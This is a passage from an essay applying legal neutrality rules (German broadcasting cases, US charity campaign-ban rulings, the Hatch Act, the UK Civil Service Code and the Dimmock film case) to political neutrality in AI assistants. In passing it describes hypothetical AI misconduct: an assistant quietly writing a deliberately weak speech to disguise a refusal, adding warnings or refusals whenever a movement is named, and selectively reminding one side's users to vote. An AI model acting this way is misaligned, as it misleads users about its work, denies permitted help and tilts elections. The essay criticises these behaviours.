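- Evidence: the claimant needs scientific expert opinions that give sufficient indications of such deficits.

The judges made the test hard to meet partly because they saw diversity and balance as goals that broadcasters can approach but never fully reach. They also wanted to protect broadcasters' editorial freedom. If a lower court thinks a claimant has met the test, it must refer the question to the Federal Constitutional Court.

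The judges sent the woman's case back to Bavaria, but the presiding judge, Ingo Kraft, called it "extremely doubtful" that she would get a referral, according to Heise's *Broadcasting Contribution*. Other claimants have done badly since. In VG Regensburg's *Erfolglose Klage gegen die Festsetzung von Rundfunkbeiträgen* (2026), decided in March, a man relied on a template apparently available online, backed by numerous press articles. The court saw no reason to investigate further and found no failure. A Munich court reached a similar conclusion in July in a case whose file included a 230-page "fee blocker" (VG München, 2026). No court appears to have found a gross failure so far.

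The test offers little protection if nobody can pass it, and an individual who can't afford a two-year content study has little chance of doing so. But the judges had a good reason to ask for such a study. Press articles about bad programmes show that failures happen but not how common they are, and the same is true of screenshots of bad chatbot answers.

### Giving an answer due weight

Suppose a user asks an assistant, "Has the world been getting cooler over the past ten years?" Equal treatment of both sides would produce something like Lawson's interview, while due weight allows the assistant to answer no and cite the temperature record. If the user then asks whether the UK should delay its net zero target, the assistant should set out the main positions, because temperature data can't settle how much people should pay to limit warming.

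Many questions mix facts and forecasts. The answer to "Will net zero make my bills higher?" depends on gas prices, government policy and the period the user has in mind. The assistant can state current costs as facts, but it should present forecasts as forecasts and explain why they differ.

The developer still has to decide which facts are settled. It could name in advance the sources it will normally accept, such as national statistics offices and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. In the Dimmock case, an English judge assessed a climate film for schools against the panel's findings. Critics could then challenge the choice of sources, which is easier than challenging a model's unexplained judgment. Ofcom's test, which depends on whether politicians are debating an issue, would be a bad substitute, because a party could make any fact count as unsettled by denying it.

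Official sources can be wrong too, and developers can declare a question settled too early. In February 2021 Facebook began removing claims that the COVID-19 virus was man-made. It stopped that May, as scientists and governments took the possibility of a laboratory origin more seriously. A list of settled facts therefore needs review dates and a way to appeal. The assistant should also say how strong the evidence is, so that "nearly all studies agree" doesn't become "there is no debate".

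### Auditing answers in bulk

The German test suggests looking for slant across a large sample. For example, an auditor might collect 1,000 answers to "Should my city adopt rent control?" and find that each presents both sides fairly, but 640 begin with the case against rent control. If the order were random, the auditor would expect about 500, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5), or roughly 16. No single user would have grounds for complaint, but 640 is almost nine standard deviations above 500, so chance can't explain the difference.

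The auditor would still need to find out whether the order matters to readers. The same sample could show whether the assistant attaches more warnings to one side's arguments or gives weaker evidence for them. Unequal numbers don't prove bias by themselves, because the evidence may favour one side. Experts would have to compare the answers with the research, much as the German judges expect.

A developer shouldn't copy the German unit of judgement exactly. If an auditor combined all political topics, opposite slants on different issues could cancel out, as they did for many of the models that Aldahoul and colleagues tested. Ofcom's rule for local radio is more useful because it applies to a station's whole output on the same or related issues. Even under that rule, an assistant that gave half its users one side and half the other would pass, so each answer also needs to meet a minimum standard.

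The threshold of gross failure is also too lenient for a developer, which can retrain a model without anyone having to strike down a national broadcasting fee. Two years is too long a period because developers replace their models every few months. A two-year average would mix several assistants and could hide a serious slant in the current one.

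## How does tax law separate nonpartisan education from campaigning?

US tax law forbids charities to support or oppose candidates, but lets them take sides on issues. A conservation charity can campaign for a logging ban and stay tax-exempt, but it can lose its exemption if it tells people to vote for the senator who proposed the ban. An AI assistant could follow the same distinction and use tax law's criteria for voter guides with little change. Other parts of the law would work less well, because the Internal Revenue Service decides many cases by weighing all the circumstances and rarely punishes anyone.

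### The campaign ban

Section 501(c)(3) of the tax code exempts charitable, religious, educational and similar organisations from income tax, and their donors can deduct what they give. In return, an organisation may not "participate in, or intervene in" an election campaign "on behalf of (or in opposition to) any candidate for public office". Publishing a statement for or against a candidate is enough to break the rule. Many people call it the Johnson Amendment, because Lyndon Johnson proposed it as a senator in 1954.

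The ban on campaign intervention has no minimum threshold, so a single endorsement can violate it. Congress does let charities lobby, as long as lobbying isn't a substantial part of their work. Charities may also argue for positions on public issues, including issues that divide the candidates. The law therefore requires charities to be neutral about candidates but not about issues. The Hatch Act, which restricts campaigning by federal employees, makes a broadly similar distinction.

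The ban applies to the organisation, and its leaders can still speak for themselves. The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 2007–41* (2007), which works through 21 invented situations, contrasts a university president with a minister. The president endorses a candidate in a column called "My Views" in the alumni newsletter. The university has intervened in the campaign, even though the president paid for the column himself, because the newsletter is its official publication. The minister endorses a candidate at the candidate's headquarters without claiming to speak for the church, so the church has not intervened.

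The IRS treats a statement on a charity's website like a printed one, and holds the charity responsible for the links it posts, even if it doesn't control the linked pages. If a chatbot on the website endorsed a candidate, the charity would probably be responsible for that too. A charity that deploys a chatbot therefore needs it to be neutral between candidates, whatever the developer's rules allow.

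### When issue speech becomes campaigning

A charity can violate the ban on campaign intervention without telling anyone how to vote. The IRS lists seven key factors for deciding when speech about an issue counts as intervention, and three of its example situations show how they apply.

- College bill: shortly before a primary, a university runs newspaper advertisements about a bill to help residents attend college. They report that Senator C, who is a candidate, has opposed similar measures, and ask readers to tell him to vote for this one.
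- School funding: shortly before an election, an education charity runs radio advertisements with statistics about poorly funded schools. They ask listeners to tell Governor E, who is running again, what they think.
- Mass transit: a month before an election, the director of a community charity says in a speech that the district needs mass transit and that more highway funding won't help. He then urges the audience to use their power when they vote for state senator.

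| Factor | College bill | School funding | Mass transit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies a candidate | Yes | Yes | Not by name |
| Approves or disapproves of a candidate's position | Yes | Not directly | Not directly |
| Comes close to the election | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mentions voting or the election | No | No | Yes |
| Concerns an issue that divides the candidates | No | Yes | Yes |
| Belongs to a continuing series on the issue | Not stated | No | Not stated |
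| Is timed to an outside event, such as a vote on a bill | Yes | No | None mentioned |
| Result | Allowed | Intervention | Intervention |

The university keeps its exemption even though it criticises a candidate by name, while the director puts the charity's exemption at risk without naming anyone. The university had a reason to advertise when it did, because the Senate was about to vote on the bill. The education charity had no such reason for its timing, and the governor's opponent was already attacking him over school funding.

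This approach catches disguised endorsements, but it makes a charity's legal position depend on events outside its control. If Senator C's opponent had started talking about college costs, the university's advertisements would have become riskier even if their wording stayed the same. An assistant under the same test would need to follow every local campaign to know which answers about schools or buses were safe.

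The IRS also warns that several activities together can produce a different result from each one alone, and conversations with an assistant often combine activities. Suppose a transit charity's chatbot argues for a new rail line, tells the user which candidate supports it, and then explains where to vote. Each answer might be acceptable alone, but together they resemble the director's speech.

An assistant that stays neutral on the rail line avoids this problem, so issue neutrality makes candidate neutrality easier to maintain. An assistant that argues for one side has to be more careful. If the user asks about the candidates, it could describe all their positions in the same way and leave its own argument out of the comparison.

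An organisation can also intervene in a campaign by choosing which voters to help. In another of the IRS's situations, an environmental charity telephones voters and asks for their views. If a voter agrees with the incumbent, the caller thanks them and hangs up. If the voter agrees with the challenger, the caller stresses the importance of voting and offers a lift to the polls. An assistant that remembers its users' politics could do much the same by reminding only those on one side to vote. The reminders themselves would contain nothing partisan, so a tester would have to compare which users received them.

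Writing advocacy at a user's request is easier to reconcile with the ban, at least by analogy. A museum that rents its hall to the public may rent it to a candidate for a fundraising dinner at the usual price, but a theatre that rents its mailing list to one candidate and refuses the others has intervened in the campaign. An assistant that writes a campaign speech for whichever candidate the user names is more like the museum, because the service is open to everyone and the speech belongs to the user. If it writes for one candidate and refuses a rival, it is like the theatre.

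### Four voter guides

The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 78-248* (1978) uses four cases to explain when a charity may publish information about candidates.

1. A charity publishes the votes of every member of Congress on a wide range of major issues each year, without comment. This is allowed.
2. A charity asks every candidate for governor about a wide range of issues and publishes all the replies. It chooses the issues only for their importance and interest to the electorate as a whole, and shows no bias in the questions or the guide. This is allowed.
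3. A charity publishes a similar guide, but some of its questions are biased. This is campaign intervention.
4. A land conservation charity publishes incumbents' votes on conservation and distributes them widely during an election campaign. The guide is factual and endorses nobody, but this is still intervention.

The conservation guide shows that a voter guide can be accurate without being nonpartisan. A reader who learned only how incumbents voted on land would have a distorted basis for choosing between them. The IRS concluded from the guide's narrow focus that its purpose wasn't nonpartisan education.

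Two years later, the IRS allowed some guides like this. According to the IRS's *Published guidance on political campaign activity of 501(c)(3) organizations*, a charity may in some circumstances publish incumbents' votes on the issues it cares about. Timing and distribution matter under the later ruling, so a newsletter for a few thousand members is safer than a guide sent across a state just before an election. A public assistant can't rely much on this ruling, because anyone can consult the assistant the day before the vote.

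### Comparing two candidates

If a voter asks an assistant, "How do Lee and Novak compare for governor?", the voter-guide rulings suggest how to choose and word the topics in the answer, and what to leave out.

The assistant should cover a wide range of issues, chosen for their importance to voters in general. If Lee talks mostly about schools and Novak mostly about crime, it should cover both, along with taxes, health care and other matters a governor can influence. As with the name-swap rule, the developer could set most of the list in advance.

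Wording can be biased even when the facts are right. "Lee wants to protect renters, while Novak sides with landlords" describes their disagreement in Lee's terms. "Lee would cap annual rent increases at 5%, and Novak opposes a cap" gives the voter more information and is fairer to Novak. The assistant shouldn't add that Novak's plan is more realistic, but it could report an independent estimate of what each plan would cost.

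The 2007 ruling also offers guidance on how to present candidates. In one situation, a charity's online guide links to each candidate's official website with the same neutral sentence. In another, a historical society invites four candidates to speak on different dates and announces that it chose the order at random and that one candidate declined. An assistant could similarly vary the order of the candidates and tell the voter when it can't find a candidate's position, since the voter might otherwise assume the candidate has no ideas.

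If the voter asks only about conservation, an answer limited to conservation is fine, because the voter chose the topic. But if a conservation charity's chatbot receives the general question and discusses only conservation, its answer has the same problem as the fourth voter guide.

The voter could also give their own views and ask which candidate matches them best. The rulings concern signs that the organisation prefers a candidate, whereas a match is supposed to reflect the voter's preferences. Matching therefore seems compatible with candidate neutrality if the assistant considers every candidate on a wide range of issues and applies the voter's answers consistently. The Dutch chatbots that favoured two parties would not meet this standard.

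The rulings are little help when a candidate says something false. The charity in the second case just publishes the replies, and a correction can look like the kind of comment the IRS tells charities to avoid. An assistant would still have to correct false claims, using the same standard for both candidates.

### What counts as educational?

An organisation that takes sides on issues can obey the campaign ban and still fail to qualify as educational. A 1959 Treasury regulation allows an educational organisation to advocate a viewpoint if it gives a "sufficiently full and fair exposition of the pertinent facts" for people to form their own opinions. It doesn't qualify if its main function is to present unsupported opinion.

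Officials could not apply this standard consistently, though it sounds reasonable and resembles developers' promises of balanced information. *Big Mama Rag*, a feminist monthly in Colorado, gave away about 2,100 of the 2,700 copies of each issue and depended on donations, so its publisher applied for a tax exemption in 1974. The IRS refused, partly because of the paper's political commentary and its articles promoting lesbianism. Officials told the publisher's lawyer that they could approve the application only if the publisher agreed not to present homosexuality as normal. A district court upheld the refusal because it found the paper's stance too "doctrinaire".

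In *Big Mama Rag, Inc. v. United States* (1980), the D.C. Circuit reversed that decision and held that the regulation was unconstitutionally vague, partly because it did not make clear who had to meet the standard. The IRS's handbook equated advocacy with "controversial" subjects, and officials had applied the standard to only a few groups outside the political mainstream. A developer that demands balance only on "controversial" topics runs a similar risk, since its staff may not notice the contested assumptions they share.

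The standard's requirements were also unclear. The judges asked whether an exposition could be fair without being full, which facts were pertinent, and who would decide. They objected to a test that depended on the reactions of individual members of the public, which vary. Stray's proposal for AI partly avoids this objection because it measures how many people on each side consider an answer fair, whereas an IRS official had to guess the public's reactions.

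The government suggested two ways to make the standard clearer, one of which was to separate fact from opinion. The judges tried this on an article about a guilty plea. Most of the article was ordinary reporting, but the writer concluded that the government had shown how women were bound together "in the struggle". The judges couldn't say whether that conclusion was a fact, or how much support it needed, and suspected that readers' answers would depend on whether they agreed with it.

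The other suggestion was to separate appeals to the mind from appeals to emotion. The judges considered the bumper stickers "Smoking rots your lungs" and "Smoking is hazardous to your health" equally educational, although the first is more emotional. They also rejected the idea that an educational organisation must present views it opposes, so one-sidedness alone was no reason to refuse an exemption.

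### Judging the method

After this defeat, the IRS proposed to judge how an organisation argued, regardless of its view. It first defended this "methodology test" in a case about the National Alliance, a white supremacist group. The group's newsletter listed violent incidents and the names of Jewish people in important positions, and moved from these to claims about whole races and calls for violent expulsion. In *National Alliance v. United States* (1983), the D.C. Circuit held that the newsletter could not be educational under any reasonable definition, because it offered no reasoning to connect its supposed facts with its conclusions. The court said that the test made the regulation less vague, but did not decide whether the test made the regulation clear enough.

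The IRS's *Rev. Proc. 86-43* (1986) published the test. It lists four signs that an organisation's method is not educational.

1. A significant part of its communications presents views without supporting facts.
2. It distorts the facts it uses.
3. It makes substantial use of inflammatory and disparaging language, and bases its conclusions more on strong feelings than on objective evaluation.
4. It doesn't try to help its audience understand, because it ignores what they already know about the subject.

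Any one of these counts against the organisation, but the IRS may still accept it in exceptional circumstances after considering all the facts.

The test works differently from a balance rule. Suppose someone asks an assistant, "Should our city make its buses free?" and it replies:

"Yes. Fares pay for only 12% of the bus budget. During a six-month trial on Route 9, the number of passengers rose by a third and buses spent less time at each stop. The council should extend the trial to every route."

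This answer probably passes if its figures are right, because it supports its view with facts, insults nobody and is easy to follow. It would fail if the extra passengers had come mainly because a nearby railway line was closed, since crediting free travel for the increase would then distort the facts. Calling supporters of fares "heartless" would also count against it.

But the answer leaves out who would pay for the missing 12%. The methodology test allows this omission because it requires an argument to be sound enough to learn from but doesn't require the other side. OpenAI's default would not allow it, since the user asked an open question on a matter with several reasonable answers. For such questions, the test is too weak to define neutrality.

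It suits requested advocacy better. A user who asks for an op-ed supporting free buses wants a one-sided piece, and the four signs set a minimum standard for it that is the same whichever side the user chose. A tester could request the opposing op-ed and assess both. If one contained accurate evidence and the other only slogans, the assistant would be favouring a side.

Such a test should pay particular attention to facts. The judges in *Big Mama Rag* remarked that statistics are easy to distort and of questionable educational value. Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasive methods reduced accuracy, which gives some support for this worry. An assistant could therefore meet the first criterion by citing a dozen figures but fail the second because several are wrong.

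The third criterion is the least suitable for assistants. It makes sense for answers in the assistant's own voice, but people who ask for a protest speech usually want some anger in it. Strong language may also come more naturally to people who want change than to people defending current policy, so a strict rule about tone could favour the second group.

The old regulation remains in force, and the Congressional Research Service's *501(c)(3) Organizations* describes the methodology test as a supplement to it. Reed (2017), a legal scholar, argues that the two together are still too vague. Reed also identifies a fifth factor, whether the organisation presents opposing viewpoints, that is missing from the published list. If officials consider that factor, groups that follow the published test can still fail. Developers could make the same mistake by publishing one standard for one-sided writing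 and training their models on another.

### Unpredictable rules, rare penalties

The IRS decides campaign cases with a facts-and-circumstances test whose seven factors have no fixed weights. Legal experts discussed the results at a panel in August 2007, two months after the 21 situations appeared. They wanted the rules changed and debated whether a bright-line rule would be better, according to OMB Watch's *Overcaution and Confusion* (2007).

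A bright-line rule could, for example, prohibit charities only from naming a candidate and urging a vote. Charities would know exactly what they could say, but the director could still give the transit speech every year. An AI developer could combine the two approaches, using fixed rules for plain cases, such as an assistant volunteering an endorsement, and judgment for disguised ones.

Penalties are also rare. The IRS (2008) reported that it examined fewer than half of the allegations it had received since 2004. It found campaign intervention in more than two-thirds of the organisations it examined, but usually just warned them, and proposed to revoke an exemption in only a few egregious cases. One church lost its exemption after it placed newspaper advertisements, four days before the 1992 election, urging Christians not to vote for Bill Clinton.

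Later figures are no higher. The IRS investigated 205 charities for alleged campaign activity in the eight fiscal years to 2017, about 26 a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Litigation Highlights Debate About IRS Enforcement* (2026). Some pastors have tried to provoke a test case. In 2008, more than 30 churches took part in the first "Pulpit Freedom Sunday", whose organisers encouraged pastors to preach about candidates. The IRS investigated one of the churches and soon dropped the case.

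Few investigations could mean that most charities obey the ban or that the IRS doesn't look for violations. The pastors' protest suggests the second explanation for at least some churches. Weak enforcement also gives courts few chances to clarify the vague parts of the rule.

When officials did look closely, they sometimes used poor methods. In May 2013 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reported that IRS staff had selected applications for extra review by names such as "Tea Party" and "Patriots". Many of these groups had applied under section 501(c)(4), which, unlike section 501(c)(3), permits some campaigning. Staff therefore had a legitimate reason to ask how much campaigning each group planned, but a group's name was weak evidence of that, and some applicants waited years. A follow-up report in 2017 found that staff had also used terms associated with the left, including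 "Progressive" and "Occupy".

Using terms from both sides doesn't fix the method, because each group was still delayed because of its name, not its conduct. An assistant makes the same mistake if it adds warnings or refuses whenever a request mentions a particular movement. A name-swap test can reveal this mistake for movements as well as candidates.

### The dispute over churches

Churches have to obey the campaign ban like other charities. In August 2024 two churches and two religious nonprofits, including National Religious Broadcasters, sued the IRS in Texas, arguing that the ban violated their freedom of speech and religion. The government at first defended the ban by saying that Congress doesn't have to subsidise political speech.

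The government changed its position after President Trump took office, and in July 2025 it joined the plaintiffs in asking the court to approve a settlement. Bloomberg Law's *IRS Says Religious Groups Can Discuss Politics During Services* reports that both sides read the ban as not covering a church's speech about "electoral politics viewed through the lens of religious faith" when the church speaks to its own congregation, through its usual channels and in connection with services. The settlement would have permanently stopped the IRS from enforcing the ban against the two churches.

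Some supporters of the settlement argued that the ban was too vague and invited discrimination against churches. Opponents worried that undisclosed donors would use churches to influence elections. Americans United for Separation of Church and State also objected that the parties were bypassing Congress, which had considered many bills to weaken the ban without passing one.

On March 31, 2026, the court dismissed the case without deciding whether the ban was constitutional. Two federal statutes prevent courts from blocking the collection of a tax in advance or issuing declaratory judgments about federal taxes, and the court held that both applied. The churches had argued that their case concerned speech, not tax, but the court answered that they were asking for relief from a condition on a tax benefit. A church that loses its exemption can still challenge that loss afterwards.

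Three days later, the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury and IRS to Provide Guidance to Religious Organizations* (2026) announced new guidance, which does not seem to have appeared yet. The announcement repeated the view that genuine communications within a house of worship on matters of faith are not campaign intervention.

The plaintiffs appealed. In September the Justice Department told the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Texas, that it largely agreed with them (Accounting Today, *DOJ sides with churches in political speech case*, 2026), and it asked the court to reverse the dismissal (da Silva, *DOJ Asks Fifth Circuit to Revive NRB's Johnson Amendment Case*, National Religious Broadcasters, 2026). The court appears not to have ruled by early December.

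The ban therefore remains law for all 501(c)(3) organisations, including churches, but the government reads it more narrowly for religious services and shows little interest in enforcing it. Hamill observes in *Who Has Standing to Challenge the Johnson Amendment?* (2026) that the IRS isn't litigating such cases. Christianity Daily's *Megachurch Pastor’s Political Endorsements Renew Debate Over Johnson Amendment* (2026) reports that a New Mexico pastor publicly backed two Republican candidates before the November midterms.

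The government's reading would make the audience and the channel decisive. A chatbot that anyone can use on a church's website isn't addressed only to the congregation. Even one restricted to members might not qualify, because a church could hardly call a new chatbot one of its customary channels.

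## What do the neutrality rules for civil servants and teachers add?

These rules require people to be neutral while doing their jobs. A US postal worker can campaign for a senator on Saturday but not while delivering mail on Monday, and a teacher in England can show a class a partisan film but not promote its message. Anthropic makes a similar comparison when it asks Claude to keep political opinions to itself, as most professionals do. The comparison only partly works, because an assistant is never off duty and it writes campaign speeches on request, which civil servants may not do at work. But an assistant can still follow the rules' requirements to keep its own opinions private and serve all sides equally.

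### The Hatch Act

The Hatch Act of 1939 limits the political activity of US federal employees. eCFR's *Political Activities of Federal Employees* (1994), which implements the Act, defines political activity as activity "directed toward the success or failure" of a political party, a candidate for partisan office or a partisan political group. "Partisan" here means only "related to a political party". Employees may therefore campaign on a referendum that isn't identified with a party, and may publicly give their opinions on political subjects.

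Most employees may also campaign for candidates on their own time, but not while on duty, in a federal building, wearing a uniform or official insignia, or in a government vehicle. In one of the regulations' many examples, a postal worker who delivers mail in her own car may put a campaign sticker on it but must cover the sticker while on duty. In another, an employee on an unpaid lunch break may stuff envelopes for a candidate in a park but not in a federal building's cafeteria.

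Some limits apply at all times. For example, employees may not use their official titles while campaigning. Staff at the FBI, the CIA and certain other agencies may not campaign together with a party or candidate even when off duty, according to the U.S. Office of Special Counsel's *Federal Employee Hatch Act Information*. They may still speak as individuals. One of them could print a thousand fliers recommending a candidate and hand them out at a shopping mall, but could not hand out the campaign's own fliers. Penalties for breaking the Act range from a reprimand to dismissal and a five-year ban from federal employment.

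### How a slogan becomes partisan

Whether the same words count as political activity can change depending on who is running for office. People began using "#resist" after the 2016 election to oppose the Trump administration's policies. In November 2018, the Office of Special Counsel (OSC), which investigates Hatch Act violations, told federal employees not to use it against Trump at work. Trump was already running for re-election, and OSC thought the slogan had become tied to whether he would win.

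OSC's guidance on impeachment, which FEDweek reprinted, separated discussion from advocacy. Two employees could discuss whether Trump should be impeached and give their own opinions, but neither could put up an "#Impeach45" poster in the office.

The U.S. Office of Special Counsel (OSC) relaxed these limits after the 2020 election, in an opinion it reissued with its *Hatch Act Advisory Opinion Rescinding Advisory Opinions* (2025). The table shows what employees may do at work.

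| Item or activity | While the person is a candidate | After Election Day |
|---|---|---|
| Wearing a candidate's campaign hat | No | Yes, unless the person announces another run |
| Displaying "#resist", aimed at the president | No | Yes |
| Displaying a poster for or against impeaching the president | No | Yes |
| Discussing whether the president should be impeached | Yes | Yes |
| Displaying a party's logo | No | No |

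OSC reasons that a hat can't affect an election that is over, whereas parties continue to compete. Working on a recount still counts as political activity because it could change the result.

A slogan can also divide people along party lines without being partisan in this sense. *Hatch Act Advisory Opinions*, a list of guidance from the U.S. Office of Special Counsel, puts an opinion on Black Lives Matter under "Nonpartisan Activity".

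In May 2024 the U.S. Office of Special Counsel (OSC) adopted a stricter rule, which banned campaign items for current political figures from the workplace year-round. It dropped the rule in April 2025, after Trump had removed its head, Hampton Dellinger. According to *OSC Announces Updates to Hatch Act Enforcement Rescinds past Advisory Opinions* (2025), OSC decided that the ban restricted employees' free speech too much, and that supporting a candidate doesn't necessarily mean supporting the candidate's party. The ban was also awkward to apply because it covered only campaign items, so OSC had to consider whether an employee had bought an item at a rally before the election or at an inauguration event afterwards. Government Executive's *Some Hatch Act restrictions loosened under the Trump administration* (2025) reported that employees might now be able to display both Trump and Harris items.

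OSC also went back to reporting violations by senior White House staff to the president instead of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which decides other Hatch Act cases. OSC argues that only the president can discipline these officials. The watchdog group CREW objects in *Under temporary leadership, OSC reverses progress on Hatch Act* that this reopens a loophole through which White House staff can avoid discipline. The worry is reasonable because the president may have benefited from the violation. OSC updated its guidance again in December 2025 because of litigation before the Board. As of July 2026, the definition of political activity in the regulations had not changed.

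The Hatch Act's definition is too narrow for an assistant's own speech. A clerk in a Trump hat may be obeying the law, but a Democrat at the counter could still wonder whether they will be treated fairly. An assistant that greeted users with a candidate's slogan would raise the same doubt, even the day after an election. The guidance on slogans is more useful for showing that any list of loaded terms goes out of date. If a user asks how "Bidenomics" affected wages, the assistant can answer about Biden's economic policies without adopting the label or objecting to it.

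### Serving whichever government wins

The Hatch Act mostly lists things officials may not do, while the British rules also set a standard for the work itself. *The Civil Service code* (2015) defines impartiality partly as "serving equally well governments of different political persuasions". Officials must base their advice on evidence, include inconvenient facts, and not let their own political views determine the advice. They must also keep the confidence of current ministers in a way that would let them work just as well with a future government.

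For an assistant, a similar test would be whether a user from the other side could read an answer and still trust the assistant with their own question. That user would dislike the content of an opponent's campaign speech, so the test has to be about the quality of the help. A Conservative who reads a speech the assistant wrote for a Labour candidate should be able to expect one just as good.

The Code also forbids officials to frustrate a policy by declining to act on it once ministers have decided. An official who objects to an instruction on grounds of conduct can raise the matter internally and with the Civil Service Commission, but has to resign if they still can't carry it out. An assistant that deliberately wrote a weak speech to disguise a refusal would break this rule. It should either write the speech properly or say openly that it won't.

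Officials who loyally defend a government's contentious policy in public can easily seem to support it, which can make them look partisan. In *The requirement for civil servants to “promote” government policy has inevitably led*, Grube (2015) traces this problem to 1968, when the Fulton Committee recommended that British officials take a more public role in explaining government business. *The Public Service* (Bulmer, 2026) describes the traditional solution, which is that officials may have private opinions but speak in public only on behalf of their minister. An AI assistant needs a similar rule when it writes advocacy, so that readers don't mistake a user's argument for the assistant's own view.

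In June 2026 the minister Nick Thomas-Symonds told Parliament that the Cabinet Secretary, the head of the civil service, intends to refresh the Code, but he gave no date (Thomas-Symonds, *Civil Service*, 2026). Ministers can change much of the Code without a vote. But the Institute for Government points out that only an act of Parliament can remove the core duties, which come from the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010*. One of these is to assist the government "whatever its political complexion".

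### Teachers and the Al Gore film

The Education Act 1996 sets two rules on politics for English schools. Section 406, *Political indoctrination*, requires local authorities, governors and head teachers to forbid "the promotion of partisan political views" in the teaching of any subject. Section 407, *Duty to secure balanced treatment of political issues*, requires them to take reasonable steps to offer pupils "a balanced presentation of opposing views" when political issues come up. According to UK government guidance, similar duties apply to academies and independent schools.

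Nick Gibb, then the schools minister, said in a parliamentary exchange that teachers may express personal views, although the law forbids promoting partisan ones. The exchange is on the website of the MP Julian Lewis.

The main case on these rules began in 2007, when the government sent every state secondary school a copy of *An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore's film about climate change. Stuart Dimmock, a school governor with two sons at a state school, asked the High Court to declare this unlawful. The government accepted that the film promoted political views. In *Dimmock v Secretary of State for Education & Skills* (2007), Mr Justice Burton therefore had to decide what the law meant by "partisan", "promotion" and "balanced".

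Burton said that "partisan" was not limited to party politics and that the best equivalent might be "one sided". He also approved a list of signs of partisanship that Dimmock's lawyer had put forward.

- The material treats disputed claims as obvious, or uses data misleadingly.
- It stops pupils from checking the claims and judging for themselves.
- It glorifies one side and demonises the other.
- It presents one course of action as the only right one.

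This definition is much broader than the Hatch Act's. A film that called for higher fuel taxes without mentioning a party or candidate could be partisan in a classroom in England, but showing it in a US federal office would not normally count as political activity.

Dimmock argued that showing a partisan film necessarily promoted its views. Burton rejected this argument because it would stop a history teacher from showing Nazi propaganda. A teacher could present a partisan film with suitable context and debate, but could not use the classroom to push its message.

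Dimmock also wanted the other side to get equal airtime, but Burton decided that "balanced" meant only "fair and dispassionate". If a political theory held that the moon was made of green cheese, a teacher could mention it briefly and move on. The law also did not require teachers to be neutral between mainstream science and a few dissenting scientists.

Burton agreed with the government's expert that Gore's account of climate change was "broadly accurate". But he identified nine "errors" by comparing the film's claims with the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and the expert's evidence. He kept the word "errors" in quotation marks because he was not ruling on the science. Three of the nine show how the film went beyond the evidence.

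- Sea level: the film implied that melting ice could raise the sea by up to seven metres in the near future. Scientists expected a rise of that size to take millennia.
- Evacuations: Gore said that people from Pacific nations had already had to evacuate to New Zealand. There was no evidence that they had.
- Polar bears: Gore cited a study of bears that drowned while swimming long distances to find ice. The only study either side could find was about four bears that drowned because of a storm.

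These points mattered legally because Gore used them to support a political argument. The government's guidance for teachers barely discussed them, so schools appeared to endorse them. The guidance was slanted in other ways too. It suggested asking pupils why politicians "may have wanted to ignore climate change" and how to pressure them, and every organisation on its list of possible guest speakers supported Gore's views.

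During the case, the government rewrote the guidance to address all nine points, ask why politicians "may have chosen not to act", drop the question about pressure and balance the list of speakers. Burton thought putting the guidance on a website was not enough, so the government agreed to send schools a printed copy. With these changes, schools could show the film. Burton made no order except on costs, but he found that the original package would have broken both sections of the Act.

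The legal blog Head of Legal criticised the judgment as loosely reasoned and as micromanagement of teaching. Judges probably shouldn't routinely vet classroom questions, but this level of detail helps developers because it shows which edits made one-sided material acceptable.

An assistant asked to summarise Gore's film would be presenting his views, not promoting them, so it can describe his argument faithfully without adding an equally long reply. It should also say that a seven-metre rise in sea level would take millennia. This correction should appear in the answer itself, because a general warning on the developer's website would be even easier to miss than the government's online guidance.

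### Where the comparison with professionals breaks down

The Hatch Act's limits of time and place depend on officials having a life outside work. An assistant has none, so a rule against giving political opinions on duty would cover everything it says. Reticence is therefore simpler to require of an assistant than of a person. The Office of Special Counsel had to consider an employee's right to wear a hat, but a developer that tells its own assistant not to endorse candidates isn't restricting anyone's private life.

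Reticence does not make an assistant neutral, however. Dörr, the German judge who wrote in Verfassungsblog, complains that judges avoid demonstrations and political stickers to protect their image of neutrality but leave their unconscious biases unexamined. An assistant could decline to name a favourite candidate and still pick facts that help one side. It also shouldn't claim to have no political leaning, because Aldahoul and colleagues measured one in many models. It can more honestly say, "I don't recommend candidates."

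The comparison with teachers has a different problem. A teacher knows the pupils' ages and what they have already studied, and can return to the other side of an argument next week. An assistant may know nothing about the user, who may leave after one answer. But pupils have to attend lessons, while adults choose what to ask, so an adult who wants a one-sided essay on fuel taxes doesn't need the protection that section 407 gives a child. The comparison works much better if a school is the operator, and the school could reasonably tell the assistant to add the opposing case to any essay it writes.

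Writing advocacy on request is the hardest part of an assistant's work to reconcile with these jobs. The Civil Service Code forbids officials to use official resources for party political purposes, so a British official could not write a campaign speech at work. An American official could not either. An assistant that copied these rules would have to refuse requests that OpenAI and Anthropic both allow. Assistants also serve political opponents at once, while civil servants work for one government at a time. Supporters of Lee and Novak, the two candidates for governor, could both ask an assistant for a speech on the same afternoon.

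Equal service still makes sense here if the developer applies it across users instead of successive governments. For the two speeches, this means following the name-swap rule. Reticence also helps, because an assistant that has endorsed neither candidate can more credibly write for both. The Hatch Act's ban on campaigning under an official title suggests that Novak's campaign, though it can use the speech, shouldn't advertise that ChatGPT or Claude supports Novak.

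## Could a government impose such rules on AI assistants?

A US law requiring every AI assistant to be politically neutral would probably be unconstitutional, but the federal government can set conditions for the assistants it buys, and has done so since 2025. The First Amendment stops the government from restricting or dictating most speech. Courts accepted the existing neutrality rules because the speakers received something from the government, such as a broadcasting frequency, a tax break or a job. A company needs none of these to offer an assistant to the public.

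### Why courts accepted the existing rules

In *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969), the Supreme Court upheld the fairness doctrine without dissent because radio frequencies were scarce. The case began in 1964, when a station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania, broadcast an attack on Fred Cook, a journalist who had written a critical book about Barry Goldwater, that year's Republican presidential candidate. The FCC ordered the station to give Cook free time to reply, and the Court upheld the order. It reasoned that more people wanted to broadcast than the frequencies could carry, so the government could make licence holders share their frequencies, and that the public's right to hear different views came before the station's wish to choose which views to air. The same reasoning supports the equal-time rule.

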